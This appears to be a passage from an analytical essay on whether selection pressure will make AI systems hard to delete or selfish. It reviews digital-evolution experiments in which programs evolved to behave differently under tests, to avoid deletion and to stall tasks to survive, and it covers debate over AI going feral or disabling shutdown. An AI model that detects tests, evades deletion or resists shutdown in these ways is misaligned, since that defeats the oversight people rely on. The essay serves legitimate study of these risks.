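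As a remedy, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, which people would own and AIs would run. It could hold money and computing power in its own name. They expect badly organised A-corps to squander their resources, run out of computing power and "die", leaving those that pursue coherent goals. That would make each AI more accountable. It would also give selection a clearer target by creating a population of lasting, separate entities that need resources to continue, which is closer to Lewontin's picture than anything companies sell now.

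### Drexler's parts and wholes

Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, argues that the comparison with organisms goes wrong at exactly this point. In biology, he says, an organism either survives to reproduce or fails, and every feature exists because it helped some ancestor do so. In machine learning, selection acts on a system's parts and on the methods that produce them:

- Training keeps parameters (another word for weights) that reduce errors on its tasks.
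- Researchers keep architectures that learn efficiently.
- They also keep training procedures and datasets that reliably produce useful models.

None of these steps rewards a system for lasting. Training also differs from natural selection because a failed organism contributes nothing to later ones, while each state of a model in training is the starting point for the next, however badly it performs.

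Drexler adds that it is often hard to say what the whole would be. One product may call dozens of models, each briefly, with nothing persisting between calls. He also describes fleet learning, in which many deployed instances pool their experience and all receive the same update. Knowledge then carries over from one version to the next even though no individual instance persists.

This is a strong reply to the idea that AI systems fight for survival during training. It is weaker against Hendrycks, who is concerned with what happens to products after training. Drexler himself writes that companies deploy systems according to how well they serve people, and that is a choice among whole systems. A customer who cancels a subscription drops the architecture and the weights together. In a footnote, Drexler lists economic pressure on AI and corporate entities among the ways self-preserving behaviour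 might still arise, and tells readers to beware of it.

His point about methods suggests that the longest-lived things in AI may not be agents. If a developer replaces its models every few months but keeps the same training recipe, the recipe outlives all of them. A recipe that happens to produce models people dislike switching off could spread from one laboratory to another even if every model it produced was withdrawn on schedule.

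### Family trees on Hugging Face

AI models have descendants, and some have far more than others. Evidence for this comes from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, where many records name the model from which the uploader started. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these links to draw family trees from the records of 1.86 million models. One tree of 147 models begins with Granite 3.1, an IBM language model. Granite 3.1 had eighteen direct descendants, of which thirteen were quantizations (compressed versions) and five were fine-tuned versions. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own.

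To measure inheritance, Laufer and colleagues treated each model's record, a short text listing details such as its licence, languages and task, as a rough equivalent of DNA. They scored the similarity of two records by their shared terms, giving rare terms more weight. Models in the same family had much more similar records than randomly paired models, so the inheritance condition holds, at least for what the records cover.

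Copying was extremely unequal. The researchers counted 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tuned child, and about 119.8 million pairs of siblings. Since each pair has two members, the average fine-tuned model had about 1,250 siblings, which implies that a few parents had thousands of children while most had very few. The trees were also shallow. About 21% of the fine-tuned models had a fine-tuned parent, and about 6% also had a fine-tuned grandparent, though a few chains ran to nearly forty generations. Downloads show a similar pattern. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of Hugging Face downloads to fine-tuned models, 16% to models with further pretraining and 4% to quantized ones. Only 7% went to models derived two or more times.

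Laufer and colleagues found that siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random copying errors would produce the reverse, because two siblings differ by two sets of errors and a child differs from its parent by only one. The children therefore tended to change in the same direction. Licences changed in 15% of cases, usually to a more permissive one and sometimes in apparent breach of the original terms. The listed task changed in 23%. Children listed fewer languages, mostly English, and their documentation was about half as long as their parents', often with text generated by a tool.

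In terms of the Price equation, most of this is transmission. Descriptions got shorter because people who fine-tune a model write less about it, which would happen even if every model had the same number of children. Selection would require models to have more children because their descriptions are short, and the study did not test whether any trait affects how often people copy a model. It also did not observe deletion, because its data are a snapshot of the site at one time and omit models their owners had already removed.

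The records also don't cover how models behave, so they can't show whether a tendency to resist shutdown passes from parent to child. They treat two models as unrelated if each was trained from scratch, even if the same company trained both with the same code, so they omit much of the inheritance that Drexler describes.

Which model on the site is fittest depends on what one counts. FLUX.1-dev, which generates images, had the most children, while a small program that detects explicit pictures had the most downloads and has probably spread to more computers.

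### Borrowing between lineages

Boudry and Friederich have a deeper objection to applying Darwin to AI. In the clearest cases of natural selection, each individual inherits from a few parents, so descent forms a branching tree. AI developers, by contrast, read their rivals' papers, reuse public code and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Boudry and Friederich argue that as improvements spread across lineages, the branches tangle and natural selection "loses traction". Drexler similarly contrasts bats, which will never acquire the wings that birds evolved, with laboratories, which can adopt each other's architectures at once.

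Selection can weaken when developers make their models more alike, as the earlier example of two AI variants shows. Variant A stalled 10% of the time when ordered to shut down and variant B 30%, and because customers copied B more, the average rose from 20% to 22%. Now suppose each developer builds its next version halfway between its own last model and the industry average. A's successor stalls 15% of the time and B's 25%. Customers still prefer B's line as strongly as before, but the average rises only to 21%. The gap between the variants has halved from 20 points to 10, and after another round it is 5. Selection depends on differences between variants, so it soon has almost no effect.

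In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin pointed out a problem for Darwin's theory of natural selection. If offspring blend their parents' traits, a rare advantage is soon diluted in the population. Genes turned out to solve this problem because they are passed on whole. Much of what AI developers borrow is also discrete, such as a memory feature that a company either adopts from a rival or doesn't.

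Boudry and Friederich mention that bacteria often pass genes directly to each other, even between species, and this is one of the main ways in which antibiotic resistance spreads. A resistance gene can leave a lineage that is dying out and carry on in one that is doing well. Borrowing between lineages therefore considerably weakens the claim that particular software lineages will win by resisting deletion, but it does much less to weaken the claim that features which make software hard to remove will become common.

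Which features spread would depend on what developers want to copy. They have little reason to copy a rival model's tendency to argue with engineers about being switched off, but good reason to copy a memory that learns a customer's habits over several years. Customers like such a memory, and it makes switching suppliers harder. If every supplier adopted it, all AI systems would become harder to replace, and no lineage would gain an advantage over the others.

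Similar traits need not come from a common source. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) lists fourteen features of neural networks that research groups invented independently, each three to five times. If two companies' models both resist shutdown, one may have copied the other, or both may have learned to do so from similar human writing.

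Some models have several parents, because merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. Laufer and colleagues suggest that if merging became popular, nearly all the models on Hugging Face could form a single connected network. So far, merges are much rarer than other ways of deriving a model.

### GPT-4o

GPT-4o is the best-known case of users trying to save an AI model. OpenAI released the model in May 2024, and many people came to like its warm, agreeable manner, which was partly a result of training. Arbel and colleagues recount that an update in April 2025 made the model so agreeable that it validated users' doubts and reinforced their negative emotions, and that OpenAI partly blamed training signals based on user feedback. The company reversed the update within days, but the model kept its reputation for warmth.

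In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and preferred GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. Business customers could use the model inside their own custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

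OpenAI cited low demand as its reason for retiring GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported that by then only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day. That figure probably understates how many people would have chosen it, because free users no longer had the option and subscribers had to select it over a newer default.

OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to software developers for longer. It scheduled the shutdown of the earliest version for 23 October 2026, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date GPT-4o leaves the developer service. The article warns website owners that their plugins may use the smaller GPT-4o mini, which shuts down the same day. These customers depend on a model without being attached to it, and some may not know they use it.

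Keep4o, the campaign to save GPT-4o, was still going in October 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Supporters used an online question session with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask for the model back. One proposed that OpenAI publish the weights as an archive, without the training data or methods. He complained that the company had retired the model as outdated but considered it too valuable ever to release.

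The case confirms one of Hendrycks's predictions, that people who rely on a chatbot will oppose its removal. The users protested without any effort by the model, and explaining their protest does not require supposing that GPT-4o wanted to continue. The protest also worked for a while, against one of the most powerful companies in the field.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o delayed its removal. In the formula for copies in use, attachment lowered e, the chance that a removal attempt succeeds, but n, the number of new copies, stayed close to zero because new users got newer models. GPT-4o lost its place much as Internet Explorer did, except that one company held all the weights and could end access on a date it chose. This single case can't show how often attachment saves a model, since people hear about the protests that were loud enough to make the news.

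GPT-4o's style may have outlasted the model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a later model, GPT-5.3 Instant, as an improvement in tone and conversational flow that responded to user feedback. If some of that feedback came from people who missed GPT-4o, later models inherited part of its manner. Users have certainly become attached again. In November 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that fans of that model were mourning it and calling its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. OpenAI's models seem to keep the capacity to make people fond of them, even though OpenAI retires each version that people grow fond of.

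In its announcements about access to GPT-4o, OpenAI does not say that it will erase the weights. If it keeps them, it could bring the model back. If it accepted the archive proposal and published them, GPT-4o would become practically impossible to delete, because no company or government could find and erase every downloaded copy.

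## What self-copying programs have evolved

OpenAI decides whether GPT-4o runs, and the model cannot reproduce on its own. Since about 1990, researchers have experimented with small programs that can. The programs copy themselves with errors and compete for space, and the researchers look at what spreads.

### Tierra and its parasites

The biologist Thomas Ray described one of the earliest of these systems, Tierra, in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Tierra was a simulated computer running inside a real one. Ray chose a simulation partly because he feared that programs evolving in real machine code might become hard to eradicate. He wrote one program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, whose only function was to copy itself. It located its beginning and end, calculated its length, requested a block of memory of that size, copied itself into the block one instruction at a time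 and set the copy running as a separate program.

Memory had room for 60,000 instructions, so about 375 copies of the ancestor filled it to 80%. At that point a part of the system called the reaper began removing programs, always taking the one at the top of its queue. New programs joined at the bottom. Errors moved a program up the queue, while completing certain difficult instructions moved it down, so old and faulty programs usually went first. Ray told Messenger, the University of Delaware's magazine, that without the reaper the programs would live forever and leave no room for others. Programs also competed for processor time, which the system handed out in short turns.

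Tierra introduced variation by randomly changing about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copied, and by changing bits elsewhere in memory less often. Ray gave Tierra a language of only 32 instructions, in which a program finds a piece of code by searching for a matching pattern instead of using an exact address. Random changes therefore left a working program more often than they would in ordinary machine code. Programs could run each other's code but could not write over each other's memory.

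Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. One arose from a single changed bit, which made a marker in the middle of the ancestor identical to the marker at its end. A program with this error measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, leaving out the part that does the copying. Its offspring could not reproduce alone, but when they searched for the copying code, they found a neighbour's and ran it. They spread because they were shorter and quicker to copy, until their hosts became scarce. The parasites' searches then failed, the resulting errors moved them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recovered.

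Some programs of 79 instructions evolved resistance to these parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions later overcame it. Ray tested fifteen parasites of that length and only one succeeded. Other programs, which he called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, that code replaced the parasite's record of its own location and size, so the parasite's processor time then went into copying the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct. Later came programs of 61 instructions that could reproduce only beside similar programs, and then cheaters of 27 instructions that exploited them.

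Almost all of these traits affected how programs copied themselves, and few if any made an individual program last longer. Once Tierra's memory was full, most early programs reproduced only once before the reaper removed them. They could do little to delay their removal except avoid errors, because the reaper was part of the system and not another program.

Copying also had to be accurate enough for a population to survive. In two long runs, the programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions while the error rate stayed the same, and both populations died out soon afterwards. Ray thought programs that long probably could no longer copy themselves accurately.

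### The programs that played dead

Avida, a later system, came closer to selecting for programs that survive deletion. Its programs receive numbers, and those that carry out calculations on them get more processor time and so copy themselves faster. Charles Ofria, who ran the Digital Evolution Laboratory at Michigan State University, was studying how such programs cope with high mutation rates. To separate the benefit of doing calculations from the benefit of being robust to harmful mutations, he tried to stop the programs from evolving faster copying at all.

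*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes Ofria's experiment. Whenever a program mutated, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. It deleted mutants that copied faster than their parents and returned the rest to the population. Copying rates stayed level at first, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise.

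Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same numbers, and that some programs had evolved to stop copying when those numbers appeared. They seemed harmless, passed the test, and then copied quickly in the main population. In his own, slightly different account in the magazine Discover (2005), the programs stopped processing numbers, but they were still slow only during the test.

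Ofria then changed the test to use the same random mix of numbers that programs normally received. This helped, but copying rates kept rising. Some programs now randomly skipped the calculations some of the time. A mutant that did them half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow and passing the test, and if it passed, it copied faster afterwards.

Such a gamble can succeed because the test deletes mutants only once, while the gain from faster copying compounds over generations. Suppose the calculations double a program's copying rate, so that doing them half the time multiplies it by 1.5 on average. The test deletes half of the mutants that do this, but it applies only after a mutation, so exact copies of the survivors escape it. Two generations later, the mutants have 0.5 × 1.5², or about 1.13, descendants for each one that the same number of ordinary programs would have left.

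Ofria finally succeeded when he stopped relying on a separate test. He tracked copying rates along each lineage in the main population and deleted any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Mutations could then no longer exploit a difference between testing and normal conditions.

Nothing in the programs represented a test or a threat, though Ofria joked to Discover that they had said "Let's play dead". Mutants that happened to stop when certain numbers arrived survived, and the others were deleted. Resistance to deletion evolved here without goals or reasoning, even though a researcher was trying to prevent it.

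The episode is an anecdote, though, and Lehman and colleagues do not report how many runs produced it. They collected 90 stories of surprising results from researchers and published 32, so their collection can't be used to estimate how often deletion rules fail this way. The rule was also easy to evade, because it deleted programs for a trait the rest of the system rewarded, and it judged them on one measurement in an artificial setting.

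### Selection for lasting longer

In Avida, surviving the test mattered because it allowed a program to go on copying quickly. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, tested what happens when a program's lifespan determines how many copies it leaves. They placed small neural networks in a row of cells and had each one play a video game or control a simulated robot. At every step, a network had some chance of placing a slightly altered copy of itself in an empty neighbouring cell. Networks that failed disappeared. Once the row was full, new copies could appear only where a network had died, so the longest-lived networks left the most descendants. The researchers built in the copying procedure, and it did not evolve.

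In the tennis-like game Pong, the networks evolved to hold their paddle in a spot to which the computer opponent always returned the ball, so the rally never ended and the network never died. In Space Invaders, destroying the last alien ends the game, so the networks evolved to shoot all but one and then dodge its fire. In a boxing game, networks that scored just enough points and let the clock run down replaced networks that won quickly.

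These networks left their tasks unfinished because they died when they finished. A firm could create a similar incentive by shutting down each AI agent when its project ended and basing new agents on whichever ones were still running. The networks' behavior depended on how the researchers defined death. In other experiments, a network had to keep performing a task to stay alive, such as moving a robot arm to one target after another. Schmidgall and Hays found that networks were less prone to exploit loopholes under that rule, although one robot arm evolved to spin rapidly through every possible target position.

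### Copying that arose from random code

Ray wrote his ancestor by hand, but self-copying programs can also arise without a designer. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that John Koza found self-copying programs by random search in the programming language Lisp. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) describes self-copying structures that emerged in Nils Barricelli's populations of simple interacting elements. In *Computational Life* (2024), researchers at Google and the University of Chicago started with random programs in several simple languages and set no goal for them. Self-copying programs tended to arise as the programs ran together and modified one another, even without random mutation.

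In July 2026, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues added a task to this kind of experiment in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. They filled 524,288 cells with random 32-byte programs written in the machine code of the Z80, a 1970s microprocessor. The cells formed 32 separate grids, and each grid had its own polynomial, such as x² + 3x, for its programs to calculate.

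The system repeatedly picked pairs of programs, joined them end to end and ran the result as one program. It then split the memory in half and returned the halves to the two cells. A program could copy itself only if the code that ran wrote the program's bytes over its partner's. Every successful copy erased another program, and the number of cells limited the population. Before each round, the system tested whether a program gave the right answer for three inputs. A program that passed was certain to be chosen for pairing unless a deduction for slow calculation lowered its chance, while one that failed had a 30% chance. Passing gave a program more opportunities to copy itself, but it still needed its own copying code.

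Four findings emerged:

- Copying and problem-solving evolved together from random code. Programs that solved their polynomial but could not copy themselves were eventually overwritten by programs that could.
- The tasks changed how programs copied. The earliest copiers used all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Shorter copying code, which left room for calculation, later replaced them. This happened without tasks too, but more slowly.
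- Charging programs for the time they spent on the test led them to stop as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, they evolved to stop early only during the test.
- Harder polynomials required exchange between grids. When 5% of pairings drew a partner from the whole population, solutions to simple problems became starting points for harder ones. Populations devoted to a single task solved at most 15 of the 32, even with 32 times as many programs per task.

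The drop in solved tasks shows that the best copiers can temporarily displace the most useful programs, even when usefulness brings an advantage. Useful programs eventually prevailed because shorter copying code made it possible to both copy well and solve tasks. Programs solved more of the harder tasks when the researchers built exact copying into the system than when copying had to evolve.

Some programs evolved to stop early only during the test by checking a particular slot of the processor and stopping if it was not zero. The test placed the input number in that slot, and this number was above zero in fifteen cases out of sixteen. During pairing, the slot always held zero. The same kind of trait had appeared when Ofria was trying to delete programs for copying, though nobody was trying to do that here. In both systems, the trait required only a detectable difference between the test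 and normal operation, and a benefit from behaving differently in each.

### Differences from deployed AI systems

The programs in these experiments were tiny. In Tierra, one changed bit could turn a self-sufficient program into a parasite, whereas one changed bit among the billions of weights in a language model usually makes no noticeable difference. Ray also designed Tierra's programming language to survive random changes.

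In Tierra and Avida, any program that could copy itself was free to do so. Ray did not approve each copy in Tierra, and the only obstacle Ofria set for fast copiers in Avida was the deletion rule. But a language model on a company's servers leaves more copies only if people start them or it gains the ability to start them itself, however well it avoids deletion.

The experiments also ran for many generations. In one Avida experiment that Discover describes, the team ran 50 populations for 16,000 generations each to see whether programs would evolve a difficult operation that compares two numbers bit by bit. Programs in 23 populations did. If a developer released a new model every three months, 16,000 generations would take 4,000 years. At one generation a day, they would take about 44 years. But a lineage of AI systems can change far more in one generation than a lineage of Avida programs,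 because AI developers choose changes they expect to work instead of waiting for random errors to produce something useful.

The Avida team also found that the difficult operation never evolved when they stopped rewarding simpler ones. Elaborate schemes for avoiding deletion may likewise be hard to evolve unless partial versions help. Stopping when certain numbers appear is much simpler, and AI systems may not need thousands of generations to evolve something equally simple.

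### Computer viruses

Decades of malware have not produced the open-ended evolution that Ray saw in Tierra. Computer viruses seem to be a test of the same process outside the laboratory, since they copy themselves onto other people's machines without permission and antivirus software tries to delete them.

Most computer viruses do not mutate in ways that change what they do. Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, concluded that no computer virus evolved in the usual sense of the word. Polymorphic viruses disguise each copy, for example by encrypting it with a new random key, so that a scanner looking for a fixed sequence of bytes will miss it, but the virus works exactly as before. A copy that escapes because its disguise happened to work does not pass that disguise on, so selection has little to accumulate. Programmers wrote the variants that differed more substantially.

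Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami noted in *Darwin Inside the Machines* (2011) that attackers had created over 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007. As far as the researchers knew, people had designed all of them. A defender who learns to recognise a virus by its behaviour can detect all its disguised versions.

Random changes rarely help because ordinary machine code is brittle. Iliopoulos and colleagues reported that the code used by most personal computers tolerates only a fraction of a percent of possible mutations. In languages built for digital evolution, the figure ranges from several percent to tens of percent. Programmers can also respond to a new antivirus product without waiting for a helpful mutation.

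Accidental changes to computer viruses have occasionally produced variants that survived. A corrupted copy of the CIH virus escaped most scanners because the damage had changed a part of its code that it did not need for copying. An error in Microsoft Word created thousands of variants of viruses that spread through documents, and some still worked because the one command that copied them was intact. These are small cases of resistance to deletion in the wild, although Iliopoulos and colleagues do not report that further rounds of selection built on them.

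AI could remove some of these obstacles. A program that used a language model to rewrite its own code would produce working variants far more often than one that relied on random errors, and it could change its behaviour as well as its appearance. The fact that viruses have not evolved is therefore weaker evidence about such programs than about ordinary malware. Ofria told Discover that harmful viruses would eventually evolve as his programs had.

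Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* is more reassuring. He regards computer viruses as the closest existing analogue to AI systems that spread without human control, and points out that defenders have always caught up long before a virus infected every computer. He expects a similar arms race with AI, in which neither side wins permanently. That is plausible, but people have done nearly all the adapting on both sides so far, so the history of viruses is a better guide to how defenders cope with human attackers than to how they would cope with software that adapts by itself.

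## Selection by people and selection without them

Companies decide which AI models spread, much as breeders decide which dogs have puppies. Programs such as those in Tierra copy themselves instead. Boudry and Friederich think this difference undermines Hendrycks's argument.

Dogs and wolves both meet Lewontin's conditions. Yet many dog breeds are meek and obedient, because for generations people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. So meeting these conditions can't explain why dogs are tamer than wolves or show that AI systems will be selfish. According to Boudry and Friederich, the outcome depends on who controls reproduction.

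### Domestication and going feral

Biologists most often call a population domesticated if people control which of its members reproduce. Animals that escape this control go feral. By this definition, house cats are at best partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates.

Boudry and Friederich class today's AI systems as domesticated. Some developers use evolutionary search to improve a system, but people still decide whether to launch, change or drop the result. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. An AI system would become feral if it began copying itself without supervision, as computer viruses do.

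Biologists disagree about how much control domestication requires. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) points out that domestic species arose from a wider range of relationships than human control alone, and that no proposed definition reliably separates them from other species. AI agents could easily fall between selection by people and selection without them. For example, if a firm lets an agent start other agents within a monthly budget and write their instructions, the firm limits how many copies exist, but the agent decides how they vary.

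Domestication is also reversible. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that breeding often leaves organisms less able to thrive in the wild, but that some go feral anyway. An AI system that escaped would start out with the habits its developers had trained into it, including any willingness to be shut down. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models what might happen next. In the model, selection can favour AI systems that help people, even though helping leaves them with fewer copies, if people restore the helpful ones first after a shared failure. But if people impose good behaviour through restrictions and then lift them, the behaviour gradually disappears unless something else still rewards it.

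Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People bred some dogs to be vicious, and an American Bully XL can endanger its own owner. A military that kept whichever AI systems were most lethal would be domesticating them too. It might also deliberately select for resistance to deletion, since it would want drones that the enemy can't disable.

### Marginal and full Darwinian cases

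Lewontin's conditions can hold to different degrees. Godfrey-Smith, in a book from 2009, places populations on a scale from marginal to "paradigmatic" cases of Darwinian evolution. Computer viruses that never mutate are marginal, and so are empires, which grow at different rates without clearly reproducing. Boudry and Friederich use his scale and add the degree to which intelligent agents direct the process, which they consider the most important difference between AI and living things. Applied to AI, the scale gives a mixed result:

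| Dimension | Paradigmatic case | AI systems under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with a few errors | Near perfect for a copied file, much lower for a retrained successor |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Anything from a reworded instruction to a new design |
| Division between body and reproductive cells | Sharp | Fairly sharp: developers copy the weights, while most conversations leave no descendants |
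| Reasons for success | The individual's own features | Partly the model's abilities, partly its owner's marketing and prices |
| Planning | None | Developers choose many of the changes and decide what to release |

People can direct which changes arise and choose which to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider the choice more important, because a breeder can produce tame animals from entirely random mutations. They also complain that Hendrycks never makes clear whether the variation among AI systems will come from copying errors or from designers.

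A population near the marginal end of the scale can still be unsafe. Planning speeds up change in whatever direction the planners choose, and a trait that a developer likes can spread through a product line in two releases. Being near the marginal end only weakens the inference from wild animals to AI. The argument's reassurance comes from its claim that people want docile AI and will choose it.

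### Breeding without a plan

Charles Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a definite standard, from unconscious selection, in which people keep their best animals. He wrote that a man who wants good pointers breeds from his best dogs without expecting to alter the breed, but over centuries the breed changes. Darwin used such cases to prepare readers for natural selection, in which nobody chooses.

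People select AI systems both deliberately and unintentionally. An engineer who compares two candidate models against a list of requirements is selecting methodically. A user who stays with the chatbot they find nicer to talk to isn't thinking about future chatbots, but such choices influence which behaviours companies keep, as happened with GPT-4o's agreeable manner.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) showed how selection of this sort can produce a trait that nobody asked for. The study set up markets of twenty AI agents that answered arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it. A language model wrote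 the new agent's instructions by varying those of one of the five most profitable survivors.

One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The other market ignored errors but charged one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) that an agent wrote. Its agents averaged 309 tokens at the start, so a typical one lost about 209 units a round and would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round. Average output fell to 160 tokens and accuracy to 10%. The surviving instructions included "Silence is mandatory". In eight of this market's ten runs, the whole final population descended from one founding agent.

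The agents did not know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have planned any of this. Accuracy collapsed because the model needs to write out its working to get long sums right, and selection for brevity removed the working. Rewriting the instructions does not explain the fall, because accuracy drifted upwards in runs with random removal and no market, though the change was not statistically significant. The process was also quick, with about two agents going bankrupt per round and the population turning over roughly two and a half times.

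This experiment casts doubt on the idea that human control of copying is enough. The researchers wrote every rule and nothing escaped, yet they got agents that were useless at their job. Something similar could happen with deletion. If the habits that help an agent finish long jobs also make it slow to stop when told to, customers who pay for finished jobs will favour such agents without testing for slowness to stop. But nobody in the experiment checked the agents' answers. Real customers would drop a calculator that is wrong nine times in ten, and Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor agents are less likely to succeed where people check the work.

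### Two senses of natural selection

Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of "natural selection". He relies on Lewontin's minimal conditions, which breeding also satisfies, to show that AI will evolve, but his evidence that it will become selfish comes from wild animals, which are products of blind selection. Self-preservation helps almost every wild animal leave descendants, whoever its rivals are, whereas breeders don't breed dogs that protect themselves by biting their owners.

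Hendrycks defended treating artificial and natural selection alike. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction has little theoretical importance in biology, but they object that it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will evolve. Their objection seems fair against his argument from animals, but it doesn't refute his other argument, that competition forces companies to adopt ruthless AI whatever they would prefer.

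They answer that argument with examples from the history of technology. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, partly through regulation and partly because passengers avoid dangerous airlines. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

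Boudry and Friederich admit that the comparison is imperfect. Regulators of nuclear reactors can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as loss of coolant, while AI can go wrong in many more ways. Engineers also understand a reactor much better than a neural network. They reply to this second point that breeders worked for millennia without knowing about genes, though at some risk, since new potato varieties were sometimes poisonous.

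The comparison is weaker for resistance to deletion than for safety in general. Plane crashes are widely reported, but a customer may discover that a product is hard to remove only after depending on it for years. A product can also be hard to remove without being selfish, so an argument that people will breed selfishness out of AI does not cover this kind of resistance.

### The exchange in PNAS

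The virus-evolution specialist Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS in April 2026. They warn that AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve may soon emerge. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. In ecosystem scenarios, they argue, self-copying reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs.

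These scenarios correspond closely to domestication and ferality, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider Boudry and Friederich's argument too reassuring. Boudry answered in May 2026 with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* in Quillette, and PNAS later ran a condensed commentary by him. The three responded on 2 July with *Reply to Boudry* (2026). Boudry makes his case at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, where he quotes and answers their objections.

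One objection is that nobody has central control once developers publish a model's weights. Copying and modifying the model become easy, and hobbyists, rivals and ordinary users all influence which versions spread. The three authors think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that breeding doesn't require central control, since medieval crops and dog breeds came from thousands of people making uncoordinated and often unconscious decisions. He adds that breeders with different tastes pull lineages in different directions, which makes it less likely that one selfish type will win everywhere. That is a good reply for traits on which tastes differ, but nearly everyone wants AI to be cheap, so a flaw that comes with low cost could spread across all the breeders' lineages at once.

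The paper also argues that a company's choices are only the first stage of selection. A developer may select for docility, but platforms then select for engagement, and criminals for attacks or for evading filters, which could bring selfish traits back. Boudry accepts that this happens and compares it to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive. He says that the harm comes from human intentions, not blind evolution, and that calling the AI selfish adds as little as saying that poodle genes manipulate people with their fluffiness. That is convincing as an account of the cause. But if spammers keep whichever bots survive a platform's attempts to remove them, the bots will become harder to remove, whether or not the selection is blind.

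The main objection is that companies select AI for cognitive ability, which could close the gap in intelligence that lets people control it. Farmers selected animals and plants for traits such as milk yield and stalk size, which did not affect anyone's ability to control them. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, while selecting for intelligence will make AI better at deceiving people and more likely to escape.

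Boudry replies that chess programs have improved for decades, far beyond the best grandmasters, without becoming harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an agent with access to a company's servers would need the same general skills to disable a shutdown script as it uses to fix a bug. His reply is more about what AI systems would want than what they could do. Breeders can also select directly for controllability. The Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness in 1959, and within a few dozen generations many of them sought out human company.

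In their July reply, Müller and colleagues stress that as systems grow more complex, people will judge them by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but points out that breeders also selected by outward traits until genetic engineering arrived. AI differs from breeding in scale. A hidden flaw in a dog affects that dog and some of its puppies, while a hidden flaw in a model is in every copy from the first day. If 10,000 test runs produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a model handling ten million tasks a day would fail about 3,000 times a day.

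### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The two sides disagree most concretely about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system from 2025 that tries to improve AI coding agents by evolving them. It keeps an archive of agents. In each round it picks one, has a language model write a modified version of the agent's code, and tests the new version on programming problems. Successful versions join the archive and can be modified in later rounds. Since the agents' job is to write code, a better agent may also be better at modifying agents.

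Müller, Steels and Szathmáry treat the system as a sign that AI development is moving towards an ecosystem, while Boudry sees it as breeding. How many offspring an agent has depends mainly on how well it scores on SWE-bench, which tests fixing software bugs, and Polyglot, which consists of coding challenges. People chose both tests, and no agent copies itself outside the experiment.

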